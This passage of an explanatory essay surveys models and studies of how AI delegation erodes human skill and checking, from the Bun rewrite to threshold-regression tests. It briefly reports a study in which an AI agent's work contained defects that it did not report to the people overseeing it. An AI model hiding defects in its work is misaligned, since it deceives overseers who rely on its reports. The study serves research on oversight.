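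Firms may also respond by giving up on careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), AI makes both careful and careless work easier, especially careless work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $3 of effort, careless work succeeds 80 percent of the time and costs $2, and a success is worth $22 to the firm. To get careful work, the firm has to pay $5 per success, because a careless worker would still collect the payment 80 percent of the time. The firm's profit is then $17.

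If AI lowers the effort costs to $2.50 for careful work and $1 for careless work, the firm would still have to pay $7.50 per success to get careful work. It earns more, $16.60, by paying $1 for careless work and accepting the failures. Failures rise from none to 20 percent because the firm has redesigned the job to pay for careless work. The firm earns less than it did before AI, and the worker, who used to come out $2 ahead, now only breaks even. Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt AI anyway if they can choose.

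Workers and firms can also disagree about effort when the AI is expensive to run. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who divides time between projects and ignores the AI bill for each. The worker spreads their effort over more projects than the firm would like, leaving too little attention for each.

### One engineer and half a million lines of code

Programmers now face this choice on a very large scale. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and Jarred Sumner, its creator, started writing it in the language Zig in 2021. In Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, he describes how he supervised Anthropic's Claude as it translated the project into another language in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

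The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, which translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Two AI reviewers checked every change for faults before it went in. The result didn't compile at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors.

Sumner can't have read all of this closely. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. In Huang and colleagues' terms, d was close to 1, and the compiler, the AI reviewers and Bun's existing tests did most of the checking. In May, devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported that the new version passed 99.8 percent of the tests and that Sumner still thought he would probably throw it away.

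He kept it. Willison (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has run on the new version since June, and that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a slightly faster start on Linux. Willison puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

A model in which checking always takes human effort would not have predicted this good result. If a free automatic check caught 90 percent of the AI's mistakes in the earlier example, even the worker who checks nothing would succeed 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent by hand.

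But a translation is unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's developers had also spent five years turning what they learned from its failures into tests. Sumner brought those five years of knowledge to the job, much as Bainbridge's automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand. A team that asks AI to write a new program has no old version to compare it with, and if the AI also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. A few months without a serious fault also can't show how well anyone would cope with one in code that no person has read.

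### Proofs and the specification

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only the inputs tried. Programmers write the proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to be paid to stay alert while checking it.

Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most software; verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

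People can now trust a very long mathematical proof without reading it if a machine has checked it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the first machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, from 2005, at about 60,000 lines. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and it runs to 13 million lines. To trust it, people only need to check that the statement it proves is really Fermat's theorem, which is easy because the theorem fits in a sentence.

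It is much harder to state what a piece of software should do. One proof in Anthropic and Theorem's project, for a library for RISC-V computer chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program could meet this guarantee and still give wrong answers, or fail when several threads run at once.

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same limit in cryptography. Claude formalised the main theorems behind a new cryptographic tool, working from thirty pages of arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal considers this strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for a thorough review. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the theorems are the ones users need.

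Proofs replace human understanding of why the code works, at least for the properties they cover. People still have to understand what the code is for and what could go wrong with it. That is a much smaller job, so they can give it more attention, but a mistake in it is harder to catch. The proof checker will accept a program that meets the wrong specification, and any other programs that share the specification will have the same mistake.

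People may lose this remaining understanding if they stop reading code. Programmers learn which properties matter partly by finding bugs, just as the operators Bainbridge describes learned how a plant behaves by running it. Someone who has never debugged a fault involving two threads may not think to ask for a proof that covers more than one thread. A firm could test for this the way Yin and colleagues test reviewers, by planting a gap in a specification and seeing whether any of its engineers notice.

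## Skill that fades as reliance on AI grows

In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, a worker who sends AI output unread can still do the task as well as ever, but a real person probably couldn't after a year of working that way. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) replaces the one-off choice with a series of tasks over which a person's skill and reliance on AI affect each other. Although every equation in this model is smooth, a tiny difference in how much two people use AI at the start can determine which of them becomes an expert and which can no longer do the task.

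### The delegation and skill equations

A person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The share of tasks they delegate to AI, p, is the automation share, except that here the worker controls it. The AI's own skill is θₐ. Someone with skill θ produces work with an average loss of (1 − θ)², so the loss falls to zero as skill approaches 1. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

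dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves and forget in proportion to the tasks they delegate. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the second, people delegate more when the AI does better work than they do and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

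Suppose first that an employer fixes p. Learning and forgetting then balance at a single skill level,

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

and everybody ends up there, whatever skill they started with. With Δ = 2, Huang and Vishnoi's default, skill settles at 0.67 if people delegate a fifth of their tasks, 0.33 if they delegate half and 0.11 if they delegate four fifths. This is a smooth model, and most of the damage comes early. Delegating the first tenth of the work costs 0.18 of skill, while delegating the last tenth costs only 0.05.

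### Two programmers who start almost alike

If p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. People either reach full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all skill and delegate everything. A curve separates the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other.

In one example, two programmers each have a skill of 0.4, the AI has a skill of 0.5, and κ is 3. One programmer starts by delegating 20 percent of tasks and the other 30 percent. In the numerical solution, both delegate more at first because the AI is better than they are. Both also become more skilled because they still do most of the work.

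The first programmer catches up with the AI while delegating just under 25 percent of their work. From then on their own work is better than the AI's, so they delegate less, practise more and approach full skill. The second programmer has only reached a skill of 0.43 when their delegation hits 40 percent, the share at which forgetting cancels out learning. The AI is still better, so they keep delegating more and their skill starts to fall.

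For people with a skill of 0.4, the dividing line is at a delegation share of about 0.24. Two programmers who started at 0.23 and 0.25 would also end up at opposite extremes, though they would take longer to separate.

This threshold differs from the one in the insurance example, where the clerks' error rate jumped when the machine's share of the work reached 0.6. The second programmer's skill never jumps, and an early test would even show it improving. Only the long-run outcome changes abruptly, along with the long-run error rate on work the programmer has to do alone.

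Early results would look good too, since the second programmer's output starts with an average loss of 0.327 with the AI's help, compared with 0.36 without it. But Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI would eventually do better without it than with it, and would stay ahead.

### Why better AI makes it easier to lose skill

People keep delegating more until their skill overtakes the AI's. A better AI takes longer to overtake, and in the meantime they get less and less practice. If the AI's skill is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the dividing line for someone with a skill of 0.4 drops from 0.24 to less than 0.12. The first programmer, who would have become an expert with the weaker AI, now loses their skill as well.

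Bringing back the weaker AI too late would not help. Once the programmer's skill has fallen far enough, even the weaker AI, with a skill of 0.5, is better than they are, so they keep delegating. This is an example of *hysteresis*, in which reversing the cause doesn't reverse the effect.

Huang and Vishnoi try many variations, including several skills, noisy feedback and people who misjudge the AI, and the two outcomes persist. If people also learn by studying the AI's output, the low outcome rises from zero, reaching 0.17 in the example when this learning is half as strong as forgetting. But nearly all the variations keep the same loop between performance and reliance, so they are weak evidence that the loop exists.

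Two other assumptions matter more. Enough practice always makes a person better than the AI in this model. If the best human were worse than the AI, people would always delegate more, so there would be no expert outcome and no threshold. (Chess programs have beaten every human player for many years, and people still study chess, so performance clearly isn't the only thing that decides what people practise.)

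The model also lets workers choose how much to delegate. If an employer held the second programmer's delegation at 30 percent, the programmer's skill would settle at 0.54, which is better than the AI's. A fixed limit on delegation therefore removes the threshold. Huang and Vishnoi suggest gentler measures, such as adding a cost to each delegated task, which affects workers' choices in the same way as making the AI worse.

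### Tipping in whole populations

Park and colleagues, whose model of collapsing capability was mentioned alongside the worked example, add social pressure to a similar loop. They also simulate remedies. When the AI's capability is 0.9, where 1 is full human capability, people's average capability settles at 0.159. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises it to 0.305, and requiring 40 percent raises it to 0.528. Unreliable AI has a similar effect, because people have to practise when it fails. Their capability settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

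This model uses more data than the other models of tipping discussed here, but the data provide little evidence about tipping. Park and colleagues estimate rates of forgetting from four studies, one each in education, medicine, navigation and aviation. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, so a model without a threshold would fit just as well. Some of the conversions are also rough. For example, Park and colleagues counted a test that 38 percent of pilots failed as showing a 38 percent loss of capability. The medical figure comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result later studies did not reproduce.

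Park and colleagues also extend their analysis of school mathematics scores to 15 countries and 102 scores. Their model explains 94.6 percent of the variation with three parameters. Fitting a separate straight line to each country explains 98.1 percent but needs 30 parameters, and the three-parameter model does better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. But scores differ much more between countries than they change over time, so a model can explain most of the variation without explaining the changes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports the decay rates and not the threshold.

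*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds an opposing force, because AI-assisted work tends to look alike and is worth less when everybody produces it. Each person in the model works either alone or with AI, and tends to copy people who are doing better. The payoff is b_h × skill for working alone and b_a − cx for working with AI, where x is the fraction of people using AI and cx is the loss in value from similar work. Skill rises towards 1 in people who work alone and falls towards a floor, η, in people who use AI.

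Widespread AI use therefore has two opposite effects. It makes people worse at working alone, which encourages more AI use, and it makes AI-assisted work less distinctive, which discourages it. In the simplest version of the model, two stable outcomes are possible only if

b_h(1 − η) − c > 8m

where m is the rate at which people switch at random.

In the main example, b_h is 1, η is 0, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002, so the condition holds easily. If the benefit of AI, b_a, rises slowly, most people keep working alone until it reaches 0.925, and then nearly everyone switches to AI. If b_a then falls, they don't switch back until it drops to 0.325. The tipping would disappear if AI users kept at least 73 percent of full skill.

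That calculation assumes everyone has average skill, but people who work alone are more skilled than average, so working alone stays attractive for longer. When Frigerio and colleagues track individuals whose skills adapt about as fast as their habits change, the two switching points move to about 0.96 and 0.79. If skills adapt more than about 2.8 times as fast as habits, the tipping disappears.

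The population may divide into experts and people who can't work without AI. In one set of simulations, about 40 percent of people use AI and average skill is about 0.6. Most people's skill is near 0.6 if they often switch between working with and without AI, but near 0 or 1 if they rarely switch. An employer who looked only at the average couldn't tell these workforces apart.

| Model | What drives tipping | When tipping disappears | What comes from data |
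|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | People delegate more when the AI outperforms them, and lose skill by delegating | Somebody fixes the share delegated | Nothing |
| Park and colleagues | The same loop, plus social pressure and random fluctuations | AI matches full human capability, leaving only dependence | Rates of learning and forgetting |
| Frigerio and colleagues | AI use lowers the value of working alone more than it lowers the value of AI-assisted work | AI-assisted work loses enough value as it spreads, AI users keep enough skill, or habits change slowly enough | Nothing |

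### Juniors who never learn the job

An economy can also lose skill without anybody forgetting anything, as Bainbridge feared would happen when the former manual operators retired. In Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues' *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026), people start as workers, learn by doing entry-level tasks and later become managers. Firms use the same technology to automate existing tasks and to help managers create new ones. Workers' skill grows at the rate

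φ = δ(f − τ*)

where f is the range of tasks in the economy, τ* is the range that machines do, and δ is how much workers learn from the rest.

Cheaper technology can increase both f and τ*. Skilled managers use it to create many new tasks, which give workers more to learn from and make the next managers even better. Unskilled managers create few new tasks, so automation leaves workers with little to learn from and the next managers are also unskilled. Both patterns can persist at the same technology price. If technology is cheap enough, machines may end up doing every entry-level task while nobody learns anything, an outcome Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap.

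Firms have little reason to avoid the trap. In the paper's numerical example, their profits are nearly the same in both outcomes, while new workers are far worse off in the trap. A firm that keeps tasks for its juniors bears the cost but loses much of the benefit, because the skills are also useful to other employers.

The trap doesn't arise if workers learn little from each task and automation quickly becomes more expensive as it spreads to new tasks. Each price of the technology then leads to only one outcome, and the economy automates gradually as the technology gets cheaper.

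As a remedy, Afrouzi and colleagues propose a tax on the profits from automated tasks and a subsidy for what firms spend on creating tasks, both at the rate

1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1)

Here κ is the discount that firms should apply to workers' wages when deciding what to automate, to account for the value of learning. η measures how sensitive customers are to prices. (Neither is the same as the κ or η in the earlier models.) With the paper's η of 4, a 10 percent discount would mean a tax and a subsidy of 27 percent each. A general tax on AI would also slow automation, but it would raise the cost of creating the tasks that juniors learn from.

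The paper's parameter values are assigned rather than estimated, so it doesn't show how close any real economy is to the trap. It also has no human error rate. Unskilled managers create fewer tasks in the model, but we would need another assumption to say how many more mistakes they make.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, focus on the people who will have to check AI's work. They call the loss of junior training the Missing Junior Loop, and they model the stock of human experience, S, as

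dS/dt = δ·Tₑ^γ·(Tₘ + σTₛ)^(1 − γ) − d·S

Tₑ, Tₘ and Tₛ are the time spent on study, routine work and simulations, respectively. σ measures how realistic the simulations are, γ is the importance of study relative to practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades.

Suppose study and practice matter equally and there are no simulations. Cutting routine work by half would eventually reduce experience by 29 percent, and cutting it by 90 percent would reduce it by 68 percent. Cutting the last tenth would eliminate the remaining experience, because study can't make up for having no practice. If juniors instead spent all their former working hours in a simulator half as useful as real work, experience would settle at 71 percent of its old level.

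Experience falls very steeply as practice approaches zero, but this equation has no tipping point. Each way of dividing time leads to one stable level of experience, so restoring the old hours would eventually restore the old experience. Catalini and colleagues call human supervision of AI "dynamically unstable", partly because firms keep cutting juniors' hours as AI gets cheaper. This continuing decline doesn't require two stable outcomes.

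Both papers cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. According to Afrouzi and colleagues, entry-level hiring in such white-collar jobs has dropped sharply since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same jobs has held steady or grown. This evidence fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that the juniors who are hired are learning less.

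### Experiments on learning with AI

All of these models assume that people who delegate end up less skilled than if they had not. Hamsa Bastani, who helped develop the contracting paradox, and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some practised mathematics with GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI.

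Pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice than pupils without AI, but 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Pupils with a version that gave hints did about as well on the exam as pupils who had practiced without AI. This is good evidence that getting answers from AI can stop people learning, and that the AI's design matters a lot.

The pupils were practising material they had not yet mastered, so the 17 percent exam gap shows that some learned less than others, not that they forgot what they knew. Park and colleagues treat the gap as capability lost over four 90-minute sessions, and derive their fastest rate of forgetting from it. That rate is probably much too high for people who already know how to do the task.

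In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. Those who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the programmers chose how to use the AI.

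AI can also help people learn. In *Coach not crutch* (2026), Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without AI, then tested them without it a day later. Those who had practised with AI wrote better letters, even though they had put in less effort. In a second experiment, people who only saw a letter written by AI improved as much as those who used the tool, so the benefit probably came from seeing a good example. In an earlier experiment that Frigerio and colleagues describe, people learned from AI explanations when they had to make the decision themselves, but learned less when the AI recommended what to do.

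Delegation therefore often reduces learning, but not always. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also finds that the results vary with how people interact with the AI, and that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is reducing learning at scale. The evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already have is even weaker. People certainly forget skills they stop using, but the best-known study of experts who used AI part of the time is the disputed one on colonoscopy.

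None of these experiments supports tipping. Park and colleagues see a slight sign of tipping in the mathematics trial, because pupils who got hints kept up and pupils who got answers fell behind. But a gradual model in which hints preserve more practice predicts the same result. The trial also didn't follow pupils long enough to show whether those who fell behind would recover.

The design of these experiments also makes tipping hard to see. Tipping requires people to rely on AI more as their own skill falls behind, but the experimenter mostly removes that choice by deciding who gets AI for an afternoon. A little evidence on this part of the loop comes from ordinary use. Park and colleagues cite figures showing that programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, accepted 30 percent of its suggestions at first and 34 percent six months later, and that less experienced programmers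 accepted more. The rise could mean that the programmers' skills were slipping, or that they had become better at using the assistant.

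## How to test whether error rises gradually or jumps

In the threshold model, error depends on the automation share, so researchers should set the share themselves and measure whether error jumps as it rises. This design can't show whether people's reliance on AI grows by itself. Tipping depends on how people react when their own skill falls behind, so to study it researchers have to let people choose how much AI they use. A good study would do both, with different groups of people. Nobody seems to have published such a study, or to have fitted a threshold model to human error rates at several automation shares.

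### The patterns to tell apart

The clerks in the insurance example made 2 errors per thousand claims when they did all the work. The table shows their errors per thousand at higher automation shares under four possible hazard curves.

| Hazard curve | Share 0.3 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.7 | Share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Steep slope | 7.4 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
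| S-curve | 2.0 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Step at 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The S-curve here is

h = 0.002 + 0.018/(1 + e^(−(a − 0.6)/0.03))

The S-curve is smooth everywhere, but nine tenths of its rise happens between shares of 0.51 and 0.69. In the table, it looks almost the same as the step, but it starts to rise earlier. With a machine that makes 4 errors per thousand, the insurer should therefore stop at about 0.46 if the hazard is this S-curve, and just below 0.6 if it is a step.

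In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a smooth process can also have two stable outcomes, but only when people choose how much to delegate. If an employer fixes the share of work delegated, error appears to rise gradually.

### Setting the share by experiment

The strongest test for a jump would randomly assign people to at least five levels of automation, each a different share of the work, and keep them there for months, since some skills take that long to fade. Researchers need at least two levels on each side of the jump to see that error is flat before it and flat after it. They should add at least one more because they don't know in advance where the jump is. They must also measure each level as a fraction of the work, because they can't tell how steeply error rises from a scale that only ranks systems.

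The researchers should give everyone the same test cases, so that people with a high automation share don't see only the hard ones the machine left over. The researchers should also plant machine failures, because natural ones may be too rare to study.

Researchers need to measure understanding separately from error. They could stop people partway through a task, ask what state the task is in and what will happen next, and then have them do a similar task without the machine. If errors jump but understanding doesn't change suddenly, people may have stopped checking for a reason other than lost understanding, such as trust in the machine or poor incentives.

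Finally, the researchers should lower the automation share in stages and then raise it again, measuring error at each level. If people make more errors at a share of 0.5 on the way down than on the way up, the cause could be hysteresis or a skill that is still recovering. Repeated tests at the same level would show whether the gap is closing, but this could take a long time. In simulations by Park and colleagues, recovery after the AI disappears takes between 28 and 78 time units, depending on how easily people relearn a skill they have almost completely lost. If recovery is as slow as their model predicts, researchers running a short experiment could mistake it for no recovery.

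### Searching for the break

Once researchers have error rates at many automation shares, they can look for a step with threshold regression. They pick a candidate break, such as 0.40, then fit one line to the data from people below it and another to the data from people above it. For a pure step, both lines are flat. They record the average squared distance between the data and the lines, then try 0.41, 0.42 and so on, leaving out breaks with very few people on one side. They use the break with the smallest average as their estimate.

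This model always fits at least as well as a single straight line, so the researchers have to ask whether it fits better than luck would explain. They can measure the improvement with

F = n(S_line − S_break)/S_break

where n is the number of observations and the two S terms are the average squared distances for the straight line and the broken one.

The ordinary p-value for F is valid only if the researchers chose the break before they saw the data, but they chose the one that made F as large as possible. If error actually rises in a straight line, the search picks whichever break best fits the noise. With ten unrelated candidates, each tested at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 40 percent. Neighbouring breaks share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, and it varies from one dataset to another.

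The econometrician Bruce Hansen worked out how to get a valid p-value by simulation. In the version that Hansen (2017), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, describes, researchers

1. fit a single straight line and keep the residuals, which are the gaps between the data and the line;
2. multiply each residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution, which gives artificial data with no break in them;
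3. search the artificial data for the best break, using all the same candidates, and record F;
4. repeat this thousands of times and count how often the artificial F is at least as large as the real one.

That proportion is the p-value. The search on the artificial data has to cover every candidate break because the search on the real data did. *Inference for High-Dimensional Regression with a Possible Threshold* (2024) follows the same rule for models with many variables, computing its test over the whole grid of breaks instead of only the selected one.

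The correction can change the conclusion. Hansen used 218 years of American data to test a well-known claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain level. The best-fitting break was at debt of about 44 percent of GDP, with an F of 5.66. If Hansen had chosen 44 percent in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.02. The simulation gives 0.15, so the data are compatible with a straight line. Hansen's earlier paper, *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis* (1996), found that chance could also explain a threshold another economist had reported in American output growth.

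Even if error does jump, it may be hard to find where. Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, builds a 95 percent confidence interval from all the breaks that fit nearly as well as the best one. In an example with 96 countries, the best estimate put the break in growth patterns at an initial output of $863 per working-age person. The interval ran from $594 to $1,794 and contained 40 of the countries, so Hansen couldn't say which side of the break they were on. An employer could similarly have fairly good evidence that errors jump somewhere but not know whether its own staff are past that point. *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable* (2026) shows that in some settings researchers can detect a threshold but can't estimate its location precisely, however much data they collect.

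These methods also assume that the share can take any value in a range. With five groups, researchers can tell only which two neighbouring levels the break lies between. To locate it more precisely, they would need a second experiment with more levels in that gap.

A step fits much better than a straight line even when the data follow an S-curve, so rejecting the line doesn't prove there is a step. The researchers should also fit an S-curve and see whether it or the step better predicts the errors of people left out of the fitting. If each observation is a right or wrong answer, they should replace squared distances with the probability each model gives to the answers. The search and the simulation work the same way.

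### Kinks, dates and rules

Error might also start to rise at a certain share without jumping. Segmented regression tests for such a kink by fitting two lines that meet at the break, as in Hansen's debt example. If researchers don't know whether a break is a kink or a jump, *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) provides a method for calculating confidence intervals for its location in either case.

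A change-point hazard model tests whether the error rate jumps at some point in time. Suppose a clerk makes 2 errors in the first 1,000 claims after a new system arrives and 10 in the next 500. The model compares a constant hazard of 8 errors per thousand claims with a hazard that jumps from 2 to 20, and it searches over the possible dates of the jump. The calculation closely resembles threshold regression, with time in place of the automation share, so the p-value needs a similar correction.

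But a jump on a certain date may only mean that a manager changed something that day. The researchers could avoid this problem by raising the share slowly and starting at different times in different teams. If errors jumped in each team when its share reached about 0.6, whatever the date, a threshold would be a good explanation.

Sometimes a rule sets the automation level. For example, a hospital might have one radiologist read every scan with a risk score below 10 and two read the rest. Scans that score 9.9 and 10.1 are nearly the same, so comparing them shows the effect of the second reader. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. Unlike threshold regression, it uses a cutoff known in advance.

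This design has two weaknesses here. The automation level jumps at the cutoff, so errors would jump there even if the hazard rose in a straight line with automation. The same radiologists also read the scans on both sides, and their understanding depends on everything they read, so comparing neighbouring scans can't show whether they have lost it. A rule that assigns automation by person instead of by scan would work better, such as one that gives an AI system only to staff with at least five years' experience. Researchers could then compare people just above and just below five years. They would still need several such rules, with different automation levels, to find the shape of the curve.

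### How averages hide steps

An office's average error rate can rise smoothly even if each clerk's rate jumps, because clerks can have different thresholds. Suppose every clerk's rate jumps from 2 to 20 errors per thousand, and the thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The office then averages about 4.9 errors per thousand at a share of 0.45, 11 at 0.6 and 17.1 at 0.75.

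The spread in errors between clerks can reveal individual jumps that the average hides. Under the threshold model, half of the clerks have passed their thresholds at a share of 0.6. If each clerk handles 500 claims, about half will make around 1 error and the other half around 10. If they all share the same smooth curve, most will make around 5 or 6. Differences in ability also create spread, but they should do so at low shares too, whereas personal thresholds add the most spread at middle shares.

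Researchers should use one set of data to locate each clerk's threshold and another to measure the jump. Suppose they instead used the same data for both, lining up the clerks' records at each clerk's largest increase in errors and averaging them. Random variation gives every clerk a largest increase, so the average would show a step even if each clerk's hazard rose in a straight line.

Differences between people can also remove a tipping point. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, models people who can accept an AI's answer unchecked and who do so more readily when they see colleagues do it. In a simplified version, the fraction who accept without checking, u, settles where

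u = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of colleagues' influence, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how reliably people pick the option that suits them better. Two stable outcomes are possible only if θs is more than 4. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, either 7 percent or 93 percent of people end up accepting answers unchecked.

But when Biswas simulated 400 people with different abilities, there was no hysteresis, even with θs as high as 6. Variation in skill, trust and task difficulty smoothed the transition. A company might therefore see a gradual decline in checking even though the simple equation predicts a sudden one.

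### How many errors it takes

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

opportunities for error in each group. For a clerk, an opportunity is a claim. For a checker, it is a mistake by the machine.

| Question | Error rates per 1,000 | Opportunities per group |
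|---|---|---|
| Do errors differ between the bottom and top of the step? | 2 and 20 | about 520 |
| Have errors risen by share 0.5, as on the steep slope? | 2 and 11 | about 1,250 |
| Have errors risen by share 0.5, as on the S-curve? | 2 and 2.6 | about 94,000 |

The second row is a test of the step against the steep slope. Researchers would compare clerks at a share of 0.5 with clerks who do everything by hand, and expect a difference only if the slope is right. The last row shows that with errors this rare, it is almost impossible to tell a narrow S-curve from a step by testing at 0.5.

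These numbers are minimums. With 520 claims in each group, researchers would expect about 1 error in one group and 10 in the other, and the formula slightly underestimates the sample needed when counts are so small. Researchers also need more data if they have to search for the break. Even with 218 years of data, Hansen's test would detect a kink as large as the estimated one only about 70 percent of the time.

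Repeated measurements on the same person add less information than measurements on different people. If each person contributes k observations with a correlation of ρ, the sample has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 100 claims per clerk and a correlation of only 0.01, the required sample rises from 520 claims to about 1,035. Researchers who treated the claims as independent would be too confident in their results. *Threshold Regression for Fixed-T Panel Data with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) provides a simulation test for a threshold when there are only a few measurements on each person.

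Checkers are even harder to study, because they can miss only the mistakes that the machine makes. If the machine is wrong once in a thousand items, a checker has to look at 520,000 items to encounter 520 errors. Planting errors in 5 percent of items reduces the number of items needed to about 10,000.

However, people who notice one error may check more carefully for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that it didn't report. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, so the real difference could be much smaller, but researchers should probably separate planted errors with plenty of correct work and avoid obvious failures just before a test.

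The participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of the previous round didn't correct this. So asking people whether they still understand a task is a poor substitute for testing them.

### What firms' choices can reveal

If firms know roughly where their staff lose understanding, the automation levels they choose may reveal a threshold. Suppose many insurers have the same costs as in the main example, and their machines' error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 12 per thousand. The table shows the percentage of firms that would choose each automation share. On the kinked curve, clerks make 2 errors per thousand up to a share of 0.6, then 0.4 more for each additional tenth of the work the machine does.

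| Hazard curve | None | Between 0 and 0.6 | At or just below 0.6 | Between 0.6 and 1 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope | 33% | 20% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Steep slope | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Kink at 0.6 | 0% | 60% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Step at 0.6 | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If the step model is right, firms should cluster just below 0.6, with a gap above it. If automating the last few claims were very expensive, the firms above the gap would be at near-exit instead of full automation. Neither the cluster nor the gap is enough evidence of a step on its own, because the kink also produces a cluster and the steep slope also leaves no firms in the middle.

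Real firms would produce a blurrier pattern. They don't know exactly where the threshold is, so some would leave a wide safety margin and others would cross it by accident. Different firms' staff would also have different thresholds.

Regulation can produce the same cluster and gap. Nearly every airline flies large passenger jets with two pilots, partly because the rules require it. Fixed costs, other lumpy technology and the settings a product offers can also leave some levels empty. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents and found that they were frustrated with setting how much an agent could do alone. Permission settings usually stay fixed until somebody changes them, but the engineers' preferences shifted over time. If an agent has only three settings, its users will cluster at three levels, regardless of where their understanding fails.

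Researchers can separate these explanations by testing what moves the cluster. Better training should move it if lost understanding is the cause, and changing the law or the product's settings should move it if one of those is the cause. They also need error rates from both sides of the gap, perhaps from the few firms that crossed it by accident.

The best current data on such choices come from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that programmers agreed to share. In 25 percent of sessions, people wrote all the code they kept. In 41 percent, agents wrote more than 99 percent of it, and the remaining 34 percent were a mixture.

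An automatic scanner found 0.12 new security vulnerabilities per thousand lines when people wrote all the code, 0.15 in the mixed sessions and 0.47 when agents wrote nearly everything. This looks like a threshold. Agents wrote about 40 percent of the code in the average mixed session, so if human and agent code kept their separate rates, the mixed sessions would have had about 0.26 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, not 0.15. Perhaps people catch many of the agent's mistakes only when they still write some of the code themselves.

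But programmers chose how to work in each session, and they may give agents whole projects when security matters less. The mixed group covers everything from just above 0 to 99 percent, so it can't show where the rise happens. The vulnerability rates also combine the agents' mistakes with people's failures to catch them. In sessions with Claude Code, users objected to the agent's work after about 46 percent of prompts, whether the agent was writing all, some or none of the code. So people who let agents write everything were still paying attention, though they may have been objecting to problems other than security.

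### A test with programmers who supervise AI agents

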